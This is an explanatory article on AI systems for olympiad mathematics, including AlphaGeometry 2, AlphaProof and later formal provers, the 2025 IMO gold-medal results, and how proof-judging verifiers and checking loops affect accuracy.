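Chervonyi and colleagues also measured how far the system gets with few guesses from the model. The full system solved 42 of the 50 problems. The new engine alone solved 16 of these, and the other 26 needed added points. Using only the model's most probable suggestion, with no tree search, the system solved two of the 26. With 32 varied suggestions it solved nine. The other 17 needed a tree search.

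With a single search tree, AlphaGeometry 2 solved no more problems when its search went beyond a beam size of 128, four rounds and 32 samples. It solved 38 problems with its predecessor's setup and 42 with several models and shared facts. Models trained differently on the same data proposed slightly different points, so combining them helped more than running one for longer. After only 250 training steps, one model with one search tree solved 27 problems, as many as the whole first AlphaGeometry system.

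### Replacing the language model

Wu's method, the algebraic routine mentioned earlier, adds no points to the diagram. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it and solved 15, although they could not translate four of the problems for their software. Fourteen of the 15 took under five seconds each on a laptop.

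Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's rule engine, run together without a language model, solved 21 problems within five minutes each, four fewer than the full AlphaGeometry. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, bringing their combined total to 27. Its proofs are long calculations that explain little, but they show that some problems need a cleverly chosen extra point only if the proof has to be a traditional one.

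Duan and colleagues kept the traditional kind of proof but did without the model. Their program runs a faster engine than AlphaGeometry's, and if that fails, it adds up to six points and tries again. The simplest version picks the points at random from standard constructions such as midpoints, reflections and intersections. It solved 25 of the 30 problems, compared with 15 for their engine alone. AlphaGeometry's own hand-written heuristics had solved only 18, probably because they were a short list of fixed recipes and ran on a slower engine.

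A better version favors points where something coincides, such as a point where three lines cross or a midpoint that also lies on a circle already in the figure. It finds these points by measuring the diagram numerically. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem and no neural network, it solved 28 of the 30. It also solved the 2024 problem in under 20 seconds.

One of the program's rules selects the foot of a perpendicular to one line when that foot also lies on another line. AlphaGeometry 2's point *E* fits this rule because it is the foot of the perpendicular from *A* to *BI* and lies on *KL*. It lies on *KL* because *LE* = *LB*, so the angles *LEB* and *LBE* are equal. Since *BI* halves the angle at *B*, angle *LEB* also equals angle *EBC*, so *LE* is parallel to *BC*, as is *LK*. A program that considers the lines *BI* and *KL* would therefore have *E* among its candidates without any training.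 A system called TongGeometry solved the same problem with a different auxiliary point, the one used in the official solution.

Thirty problems are a small and fairly easy sample, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings from users of a Chinese mathematics platform. Adding points at random solved 204 of them with 2,048 attempts per problem and 218 with 8,192. Choosing points with the coincidence rules solved 263 and 287. Quadrupling the number of random attempts gained 14 problems, while switching to the coincidence rules gained 59 at 2,048 attempts. AlphaGeometry solved 177, but this is probably an underestimate, because they ran it with a beam of 16 to keep within 90 minutes on their machine.

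*GenesisGeo* (2025) reimplemented the heuristic method and found that it solved more problems with more samples. The paper's own trained system, which also uses a language model, solved 29 of the 30 problems.

General mathematical ability has helped only a little in proposing points. Li, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid-Omni*, built an engine that solves 16 of the 30 problems on its own. With GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash proposing points, it solved 17. With a small model trained on 100,000 synthetic problems, it solved 22, one more than AlphaGeometry solved when trained on 20 million examples. Newer general models may do better than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the result agrees with what Trinh and colleagues saw when they left out training on pure deduction, which is that a good proposer has to learn which points its engine can use.

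The best evidence that trained models help comes from TongGeometry. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system's engine alone solves 18 of the 30 problems. Adding a language model that proposes points raises this to 28, and adding a second model that estimates how many steps remain raises it to 30. On 225 other olympiad problems, TongGeometry's engine alone solved 101, almost as many as the 102 solved by the full AlphaGeometry. Adding the two models brought TongGeometry to 183. The researchers had used problems from the same pool to guide how they generated training data, so the comparison may favour their system somewhat, but 82 additional problems is a large gain. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a geometry system for the 2025 IMO that builds on TongGeometry and divides the work in the same way between a trained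 proposer and an engine.

### How much is deduction, proposal and search

The deduction engines of AlphaGeometry 2 and of Duan and colleagues each solve 15 of the 30 problems, or half, with no added points. On the larger set of 50, AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone solves 16 of the 42 solved problems, or about two-fifths.

The rest is harder to divide, because good proposals and extra search can partly replace each other. Adding random points and trying many times raises the total from 15 to 25. Hand-written rules about which points look promising add three more, and the best trained models add the last two. Counted in this order, deduction accounts for half of the 30, search for a third and the quality of the proposals for a sixth. The trained model's share is larger if it is counted first, since AlphaGeometry 2's model needed only 32 guesses on nine of its 26 problems. The other 17 still needed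 a tree search, and the single best guess was enough for just two problems.

Random search does this well because each trial takes so little computing time. Duan and colleagues' engine takes 1.75 seconds on average, so 4,096 runs would take about two hours one after another, and a machine with 64 processor cores can run many at once. A trained model that needs a hundred times fewer attempts saves an hour or two of computing.

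Proposals matter more on difficult problems. Of the 22 problems in the hardest band of the 409, adding random points solved none in 8,192 attempts per problem, and the coincidence rules solved two. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 20 of 30 difficult problems that experts had nominated for past olympiads but never appeared in the contest. As far as Chervonyi and colleagues know, one of them, from 2009, previously had only computational solutions. AlphaGeometry 2 proved it by adding about a dozen points. Choosing that many points at random would almost certainly fail, so more attempts alone could not easily have replaced the trained model here.

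## AlphaProof: millions of machine-checked attempts in training and at test time

AlphaGeometry relies on an engine that can work out nearly everything that follows from a geometric figure. Nobody has built such an engine for algebra, number theory or combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), the other IMO subjects. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which tackles these subjects, writes its proofs in Lean and learns which steps tend to work from whether Lean accepts them. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* that it trained on millions of statements before the 2024 contest. For the hardest problems, it also trained on millions of variants of each problem.

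### A million problems and 80 million statements

People have written few olympiad-style problems in Lean but many in ordinary language, so the team adapted Google's Gemini model to translate the ordinary-language problems into Lean for training. Google DeepMind reported using about one million informal problems. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary, reports that the translation produced 80 million Lean statements, an average of about 80 formal versions of each problem.

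Many of these versions were probably wrong. On a set of representative IMO problems, the translator succeeded on its first attempt only 60% of the time, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper.

A wrong translation can still be useful for training. For example, if the translator writes < instead of ≤ in the 1964 IMO inequality about the sides of a triangle, AlphaProof can disprove the new statement with an equilateral triangle, and Lean will accept the disproof. The network then has a correct example of how to find a counterexample.

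Or suppose the translator forgets the triangle conditions and requires only that *a*, *b* and *c* be positive. The inequality still holds, as a case of Schur's inequality, but the earlier proof fails because *b* + *c* − *a* can now be negative. AlphaProof would be working on a different, somewhat harder problem, and a proof of it would be just as valid. According to the blog post *alphaproof and the imo*, the team needed many problems in Lean, but these did not have to be the original ones.

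A bad translation can still waste most of the computing time spent on it. If its conditions contradict each other, the proof is trivial and adds little to training. When someone wants a particular problem solved, a proof of a mistranslated version is useless.

### The network and the search tree

A Lean proof state consists of the goals that remain and the facts available for proving them. A tactic changes the state, for instance by simplifying a goal or splitting it into cases. AlphaProof's neural network reads up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of the state, writes candidate tactics of up to 64 tokens each, and estimates how promising the state is.

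The network has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so it is small compared with the models behind chatbots. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, it trained first on 300 billion tokens of text and then on 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs.

A tree search uses both of the network's outputs. The network proposes six tactics for the current state, Lean runs them, and each tactic that works leads to a new state from which the search can continue. Each pass through the tree is a simulation. To decide which branch to extend, AlphaProof uses a rule adapted from AlphaZero, the game-playing program. In AlphaZero's version, the program takes the move with the highest value of

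*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions the move has led to, *P* is the probability the network gives the move, *N* is the number of passes that have reached the current position, and *n* is the number of those that took this move. The first term favors moves that have gone well so far. The second favors moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried. The factor *c* grows with *N*. If AlphaProof computes *c* as AlphaZero does, AlphaProof's published settings make it about 0.08 after 250 passes and 1.8 after 16,000, so a long search tries more unusual steps than a short one.

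Proofs add a complication, because a tactic can create several goals at once. To prove that *n*(*n* + 1) is even, a tactic might split the goal into the case where *n* is even and the case where *n* is odd, and the proof needs both. The search needs only one of the available tactics to work, but it has to prove every case that tactic creates, so proving 19 of 20 cases is not enough. Chess is similar, since a winning move must hold up against every reply.

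When a search found a proof, the proof's states and tactics went into a store of 60 million examples, which the network sampled for training. One example in ten still came from Mathlib. The main training ran for a million steps of 4,096 examples each. So the network started from a small set of human proofs and learned mostly from proofs it had found itself.

### Choosing which statements to attempt

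With 80 million statements of unknown difficulty, many of them false, the system could easily waste its time on the trivial and the impossible. A scheduler, which Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker, decides what to attempt and for how long. It gives each statement a weight, and statements with higher weights come up more often:

- 1 for statements that the team labels "interesting", presumably those that the system can prove only some of the time;
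- 0.1 for undecided statements;
- 0.001 for fully proved ones;
- 0 for disproved ones.

Half the attempts try to disprove the statement, and a successful disproof removes it from the pool. Without these attempts, the system would keep returning to false statements and never establish that they were false.

The first attempt at a statement gets 250 simulations. After each failure the scheduler multiplies the allowance by 1.17, up to a limit of 16,000. A statement reaches that limit after 27 failures, by which point the system has run about 100,000 simulations on it.

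*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, ran a slightly updated AlphaProof and put 1,000 simulations at about 0.05 hours on one TPU, a Google AI chip. At that rate, a single first attempt at each of the 80 million statements would take about a million TPU-hours, or 42,000 TPU-days. This estimate is crude because easy searches stop early, hard statements get many attempts, and the original system ran on other chips. But it suggests that the main training took tens of thousands of TPU-days or more.

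### Test-time reinforcement learning

Some problems are too hard for the trained network, however long it searches. For each of these, AlphaProof trains again on variants of the problem. A language model writes the variants, AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove them, and the network learns from the proofs it finds. AlphaProof keeps returning to the original problem until it proves it or the budget runs out.

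For example, one natural variant of the triangle inequality is the special case *a* = *b*, which reduces to *c*(*a* − *c*)² ≥ 0. This is true because a square cannot be negative. A network that has just proved this case is more likely to suggest squares of differences, which the full problem needs. Mathematicians who are stuck also try a simpler version first.

The scheduler is more aggressive at this stage. Each variant starts with 125 simulations, and the allowance doubles after every failure, reaching 16,000 after seven. If search used all 500 TPU-days of the largest budget that Hubert and colleagues report for a problem, the *Formal Conjectures* rate would allow about 240 million simulations. That is enough for nearly two million first attempts, which fits the paper's "millions" of variants.

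In test-time reinforcement learning, each success on a variant of a problem changes the network, so later attempts have a better chance of success than earlier ones. This takes a lot of compute, and the extra training serves only one problem. It also requires a verifier that can judge millions of variants. Lean can do this because it checks a variant as easily as the original.

### What a 360,000-fold budget bought

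Hubert and colleagues report solve rates on past IMO problems for four budgets in their supplement. The first two rows use tree search alone, and the last two add test-time reinforcement learning.

| Budget per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
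| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The budgets range from two minutes to 500 days, a factor of 360,000, or between 18 and 19 doublings. Each doubling added about two percentage points in number theory, one and a half in algebra, and half a point in combinatorics.

The trained network can prove more than a third of these algebra and number theory problems in two TPU-minutes, a fairly short search of about 700 simulations. This is the clearest sign that it learned something from its training beyond how to search longer. The compute needed for the problems it misses at this budget rises quickly. If the system stops working on a problem once it has a proof, raising the limit from 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem takes roughly 3,000 TPU-days for each additional algebra problem solved and 14,000 for each additional combinatorics problem. At around $2 per TPU-hour, one more combinatorics solution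 would cost well over half a million dollars.

The supplement also covers the Putnam contest. Between the smallest and largest compute budgets, the solve rate rose from 27.2% to 66.7% in number theory, from 26.9% to 61.5% in algebra, and from 40.1% to 64.3% in analysis (calculus and its extensions). The geometry rate at 12 TPU-hours, 39.5%, looks like a mistake, because it is higher than the rates at 50 and 500 TPU-days (30.0% and 35.0%) and identical to the number theory rate at 12 TPU-hours.

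### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO: two in algebra (Problems 1 and 6) and one in number theory (Problem 2). Only five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the four solutions by the contest's rules and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 points. The gold threshold was 29, which 58 contestants reached.

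The systems and the students worked under different conditions. People translated the problems into Lean by hand for the systems, which ran far longer than the students' two 4.5-hour sessions. Google DeepMind (2025) later gave the computing time as two to three days. Wieser (2024) announced the result on the Lean community's forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. In response, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system that needed three days for a problem could claim a silver medal, since students would also have solved more in that time. He still called it a large advance on earlier systems.

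All three problems AlphaProof solved, and one it missed, ask for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find the smallest possible value of *c*". Lean cannot check a proof until the statement contains a definite answer. According to a reader's quotation from the paper in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread Wieser opened in 2025, the team used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate hundreds of candidate answers, and the right one was among them every time. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. A student also guesses and tests answers, but has time to attempt a full proof of only one or two.

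AlphaProof's two failures were partly due to the difficulty of expressing the problems in Lean. Problem 5 asks for the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a snail can cross a grid of hidden monsters. According to *alphaproof and the imo*, the team took more than a day just to express it in Lean, where the everyday idea of a strategy becomes a function from everything the snail has learned so far to its next path. Problem 3 is about a sequence in which each new number counts how often the previous one has appeared. The team gave AlphaProof an extra day on it, hoping for one point of partial credit, but it made no progress.

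### Reading the proofs

The shortest proof in the supplement is for a 2020 IMO problem. It concerns four positive numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* that add up to 1. Raise each number to the power of itself, so that *a* becomes *a*^*a*, and let *W* be the product of the four results. The task is to show that *W* times the sum *a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d* is always less than 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two steps. The first applies a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which gives

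*W* ≤ *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*².

This replaces the awkward powers with a sum of squares, as a good student would. It remains to show that (*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*)(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*²) is less than 1. A student might write 1 as (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)³ and compare the two sides term by term. For example, *a*²(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) is at most *a*²(*a* + 3*b* + 3*c* + 3*d*) because *b* ≥ *d*. Similar bounds hold for the other three squares, and the expanded cube contains every term of these four bounds plus some positive terms.

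AlphaProof skips all this and calls `nlinarith`, the search tactic for inequalities that also proved the 1964 problem. Its hints to the tactic include the identity *x*³ = *x* · *x* · *x* for *x* = *a* − *b*, *b* − *c*, *c* − *d* and 1 − *a*. These identities hold for all numbers, so they add no information about this problem and may have no effect. The idea was to choose the first inequality, and the tactic's search completed the proof.

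The contest proofs are longer and stranger. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who helps to develop Mathlib, called them "incredibly ugly" in the forum thread. The proof of Problem 2 opens with induction, a method for proving something about all whole numbers, but applies it to the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The whole argument is in the first case, and the rest is trivial. Another contributor compared this to the Go program AlphaGo, which made pointless moves once it was sure to win. Lean accepts a valid proof even if some of its steps are useless. Lean experts at Google DeepMind added the comments that make the published versions readable.

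Beneath the odd style, the proof of Problem 2 contains a real idea. The problem asks for all positive integers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* is the same number *g* for every large enough *n*. The answer is *a* = *b* = 1, which is easy to guess. The trick is to look at remainders on division by *ab* + 1:

1. *ab* + 1 shares no factor with *a* or *b*, so by a theorem of Euler there is a power *m* for which *a*^*m* and *b*^*m* both leave remainder 1.
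2. Let *n* be one less than a large multiple of *m*. Then *a*(*a*ⁿ + *b*) leaves the same remainder as 1 + *ab*, which is zero. So *ab* + 1 divides *a*ⁿ + *b*, likewise *b*ⁿ + *a*, and therefore *g*.
3. Now let *n* be a large multiple of *m*. Then *a*ⁿ + *b* leaves the same remainder as 1 + *b*. Since *g* divides *a*ⁿ + *b*, *ab* + 1 must divide *b* + 1, which is possible only if *a* = 1. By the same argument *b* = 1.

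AlphaProof found this trick after an unknown number of attempts. Its proof resembles one of the official solutions, except that it derives the conclusion from "*ab* + 1 divides *g*" before proving that claim. *alphaproof and the imo* reports that o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, failed the problem in about a dozen tries but produced a valid informal proof when given the hint about *ab* + 1. The difficulty therefore lay mostly in having that one idea.

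Problem 6 was harder, but its proof shows less insight. It concerns functions *f* on the rational numbers such that, for every *x* and *y*, either *f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y* or *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*). The task is to find the largest number of different values that *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take, which is two. People usually begin by proving general facts, such as that *f*(0) = 0 and that *f* never takes the same value twice. According to *alphaproof and the imo*, AlphaProof proved no such facts. It applied the two equations repeatedly and worked through the many resulting cases. The post calls this about as low a road as a solution could take, and adds that a mathematician who wanted to know why the theorem is true would learn little from it.

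So the proof that people found most impressive as an achievement was the one that looked most like brute search, though three problems are too few to generalize from. The post concluded more broadly that creative solutions remained out of reach for AI systems, but that conclusion predates the 2025 olympiad and is now outdated.

### Formal provers since AlphaProof

Many later systems put a general language model at the center and let it write whole lemmas (smaller results used in a larger proof) and correct them after Lean reports an error. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, still uses a tree search in Lean, as AlphaProof does, and combines it with a component that reasons in ordinary language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits it with a gold-medal result at the 2025 IMO. Google DeepMind has turned AlphaProof into a tool for other systems. *Advancing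 Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, in which agents built on language models can hand smaller goals to AlphaProof.

The fairest comparison of budgets comes from PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems in Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces its leaderboard as of January 2026, and these are some of the entries:

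| System | Solved, of 672 | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 | 3,200 tries |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 1 try with 10 tool calls |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 tries |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 tries |
| Ax-Prover | 91 | 1 try with about 100 tool calls |
| Hilbert | 462 | 1,840 tries on average |
| Aleph Prover, $100 limit | 500 | $23 on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip |
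| Aleph Prover, $1,400 limit | 668 | $68 on average |

The number of tries is a poor guide to how well a system does. The Self-play Theorem Prover made 3,200 tries per problem and solved eight, while GPT-5 solved 28 with one try each. The amount of work in a try also varies widely. Ax-Prover's single try includes about 100 tool calls, many of them presumably to Lean, so it checked and corrected its work many times before submitting one proof.

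Aleph Prover cost $68 on average, several hundred times less than the roughly $24,000 that AlphaProof's largest budget would cost at $2 per TPU-hour. This comparison excludes the cost of training either system's models. Later systems' training data may also have included solutions to old Putnam problems. Google DeepMind released AlphaProof's Putnam proofs only as a PDF because George Tsoukalas, a creator of PutnamBench, had worried about such leaks.

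The Putnam of December 2025 is a cleaner test because its 12 problems were new. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of them, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes another system that solved all 12, with a standard limit of four hours per problem, and reports that Aristotle solved 10. These results came out after the contest, and at least some of the systems may have had more time than students, who get six hours for all 12 problems.

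Much of the improvement comes from breaking proofs into parts that Lean can check separately. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas and a model gets each one right half the time. If it writes the whole proof at once, it succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tries. If Lean checks each lemma as the model finishes it, the model needs an average of two tries per lemma, or 20 short tries in all. This works only if a person or model has chosen the right ten lemmas, which takes insight. Lean can confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem before any of them has been proved.

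*LEAP* (2026) describes a system that works this way, writing a sketch of the proof and then proving the supporting lemmas. It also reports how Gemini 3.1 Pro did without such help on a new set of olympiad-style problems in Lean. With 128 tries at each problem, the model solved six of the 30 basic problems and one of the 30 advanced ones. It did much better when it could write its proofs in ordinary language.

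Checking can also be slow. *h1* (2026) compared its prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six open problems, and on one of them every attempt by its own prover hit Lean's time limits. If a proof relies on heavy automated tactics, Lean can time out before accepting or rejecting it.

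## The 2025 gold medals in ordinary mathematical language, and models that judge proofs

The two best-known AI results of the 2025 IMO came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind models that read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Neither used Lean, so its time limits did not affect them. Each model solved five of the six problems completely and earned 35 of 42 points, the gold threshold that year. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), an interview with members of the OpenAI team, reports that 26 of the 630 students scored higher, five of them with full marks.

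OpenAI's model worked for two sessions of 4.5 hours, as the students did, without internet access or other tools. Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. Luong and Lockhart (2025) say in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it also kept to the 4.5-hour limit. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed days, and people had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. Some systems still worked in Lean in 2025, including one from ByteDance that solved four problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, an essay by a mathematics professor, says these Lean systems still took days.

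No proof checker was used, so people had to decide whether the proofs were right. OpenAI hired former IMO medalists, and three of them graded each proof and agreed on every verdict. IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as the students' solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed the score. He said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI's proofs were harder to follow, and Alex Wei, who led the project, called their style "a little atrocious".

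Some coordinators objected to how AI companies sought approval. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Coordinators don't settle students' marks this way. Another grader, in *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". These complaints are about procedure and don't point to an error in any proof. Both companies put their solutions online, so anyone can check them.

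### What the companies disclosed

Much less is public about how the models found the proofs. Wei and his colleagues Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown described OpenAI's approach in general terms on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They let the model reason for hours, compared with seconds or minutes for earlier models, and ran a lot of computation in parallel. Brown said there was a "multi-agent component" to this but that they probably could not go into the exact techniques.

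They also trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Earlier reasoning models had mostly practised on problems with an answer that a program could check, such as a number. Wei said that progress on the hard-to-verify tasks first excited the team, but he did not explain how proofs were judged during training. Hsu told Scientific American that "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" had helped a lot, which suggests that they used a model trained to judge answers (a learned verifier).

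Google DeepMind described some similar techniques. Deep Think used "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. The team trained this version with new reinforcement learning methods on data that included theorem proving.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind differed in how much they prepared their models for the IMO. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the company's model received "very little IMO-specific work". Google DeepMind gave its model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. Students prepare in a similar way, but they can't consult such a collection during the exam.

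Neither company said how many tokens its model used, how many attempts ran in parallel, or how it chose which proof to submit. Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of compute, any human involvement and whether the results could be reproduced. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the IMO's review covered only the submitted answers.

The missing numbers matter because a time limit doesn't cap the total amount of work. A thousand copies of a model running for 4.5 hours do 4,500 hours of reasoning, more than two years of full-time work for a person. The published facts don't show how many proofs OpenAI's model wrote for each problem. If it wrote one and submitted it, the result is strong evidence that it needs few trials. If it wrote thousands and picked among them, its method was closer to AlphaGeometry's beam search.

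The sixth problem gives one hint about how OpenAI's system chose its answers. The team spent a lot of compute on that problem, and the model finally replied that it had no answer, so something in the system was rejecting its own proofs, at least some of the time. Brown could not follow the mathematics, but he said he could still tell from the model's running notes how it was doing. It wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and used many question marks when it was not.

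Brown also mentioned that longer thinking slows the experiments needed to improve a model, because testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours.

### Best-of-n

A common way to use parallel attempts is best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and then it or a separate verifier picks one to submit. The Scientific American essay compares this to several students working alone and then meeting to choose the one best solution to hand in, which would probably raise students' scores too.

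The benefit of generating many answers depends on how well the judge chooses among them. If a model gets a problem right one time in ten, a perfect judge choosing from 32 independent answers would find a correct one about 97% of the time. A judge that picked at random would be right only 10% of the time, no better than generating a single answer.

In July 2025 the model-testing project MathArena gave the new IMO problems to several models that were already public. Each model wrote 32 answers per problem and chose one, and people with IMO experience graded the chosen answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 13 points out of 42, six short of a bronze medal. The Decoder describes proofs full of logical errors and even invented theorems. GPT-5, released after the contest, also scored below 40%, according to the project's paper, *MathArena* (2025).

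Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* interprets the same results more favorably. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a problem of medium difficulty, counting the best of its four attempts. The post argues that public models had much of the necessary ability before the contest, and that Deep Think mostly realized this potential. If so, the gap between 13 points and 35 came less from new mathematical ideas than from turning partly correct proofs into complete ones.

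### A checking loop around public models

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, provide some evidence for this. They trained nothing. They took Gemini 2.5 Pro and wrote two sets of instructions for it, one for solving problems and one for finding faults in solutions. They later did the same with Grok-4 and GPT-5. The procedure runs as follows:

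1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves this solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of thinking per request and nearly always used them all on the first draft, so the second request in effect gave it more time.
3. The same model, now instructed to act as a strict grader, goes through the proof step by step. It lists "critical errors", which break the argument, and "justification gaps", where a conclusion may be true but the proof does not establish it.
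4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution, and the process returns to step 3.

The program accepts a proof only after it has passed the grader five times. If serious faults keep appearing, the program gives up, and the procedure can then start again.

The procedure solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. Huang and Yang contrast this with the models' MathArena scores, which were 38.1% for GPT-5, 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21.4% for Grok-4. They give their own score as about 85.7%, or 36 points out of 42, which is one more than five complete solutions would earn. Their evidence for the score is the proofs, which they published in full.

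The comparison is not quite fair because MathArena allowed 32 answers per problem, while Huang and Yang say only that they run their procedure "some number of times". For their first solutions, they also told the model to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later solved both problems without these hints but needed more computation, so the hints had replaced some of the search.

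A second test is more convincing because other people ran it. MathArena used the published code, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a university contest held after the code came out. The system scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 students. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7%, which would have ranked 92nd. Both used the same model, so the checking and rewriting must have made the difference.

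### The arithmetic of a fallible judge

One reason to require five passes is that a judge that is right most of the time can still approve mostly wrong answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. So only 90 of the 585 accepted answers, about 15%, are right.

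In general, if a share *p* of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the right ones and *b* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With Lean, *b* is practically zero, so nearly everything it accepts is right, however small *p* is. With a learned verifier, *b* matters a lot when right answers are rare. For half of the accepted answers to be right in this example, the verifier could accept only one in every 110 wrong answers.

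A better guesser also helps. If 10% of the guesses were right, the same judge would accept 900 right answers and 450 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the accepted answers would be right. Trying more answers does not raise that share, because it adds right and wrong ones in the same proportion.

The other remedy is to judge each answer several times and accept only those that pass every time. This works well if the judge's mistakes are random, because a second reading would then probably catch an error that the first missed. It works badly if the judge accepts some wrong answers every time. The last column of the table assumes that this happens with one wrong answer in a hundred, for example because the proof relies on a false lemma that the judge consistently accepts as true. The judge still accepts 5% of all wrong answers on the first reading, including these.

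| Checks an answer must pass | Right answers kept, of 100 | Share right, if mistakes are random | Share right, if 1% of wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 81 | 77% | 41% |
| 3 | 73 | 98% | 42% |
| 5 | 59 | over 99.9% | 37% |

When mistakes are random, three checks work almost as well as a proof checker. In the last column, 99 wrong answers pass every check, no matter how many are run, while each extra check rejects some right answers. After the third check, the share of accepted answers that are right falls.

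Both kinds of mistake probably occur. Huang and Yang found that their grader seldom missed a critical error. They expected that a few more runs would very likely catch any it missed, but they did not measure this. They used the same model as solver and grader, so the two could well share misconceptions. They suggest having different companies' models check each other.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports how well some models judge proofs. With one set of instructions, a Qwen model accepted 87% of the correct proofs, but only 33% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter set, 76% of the accepted proofs were correct, but it accepted only 56% of the correct ones. A judge trained with reinforcement learning reached about 76% on both measures. The share of accepted proofs that are correct depends on how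 many of the test proofs were correct, so it would be lower on a hard problem, where correct proofs are rarer.

Each check by these judges also took about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. That costs less than a human grader but takes much more computation than Lean usually needs to check a short proof.

### Training a prover with its own judge

The same problem arises in training, where the judge's verdict becomes the reward. For contest problems with a numerical answer, developers can reward the model when its number is right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and that many theorems have no final number to compare. Models trained this way still wrote invalid proofs and often declared invalid proofs correct.

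They solved this by training the judge first. They collected 17,503 contest problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained the judge to write an analysis and a score, rewarding it more the closer its score came to the mathematicians'.

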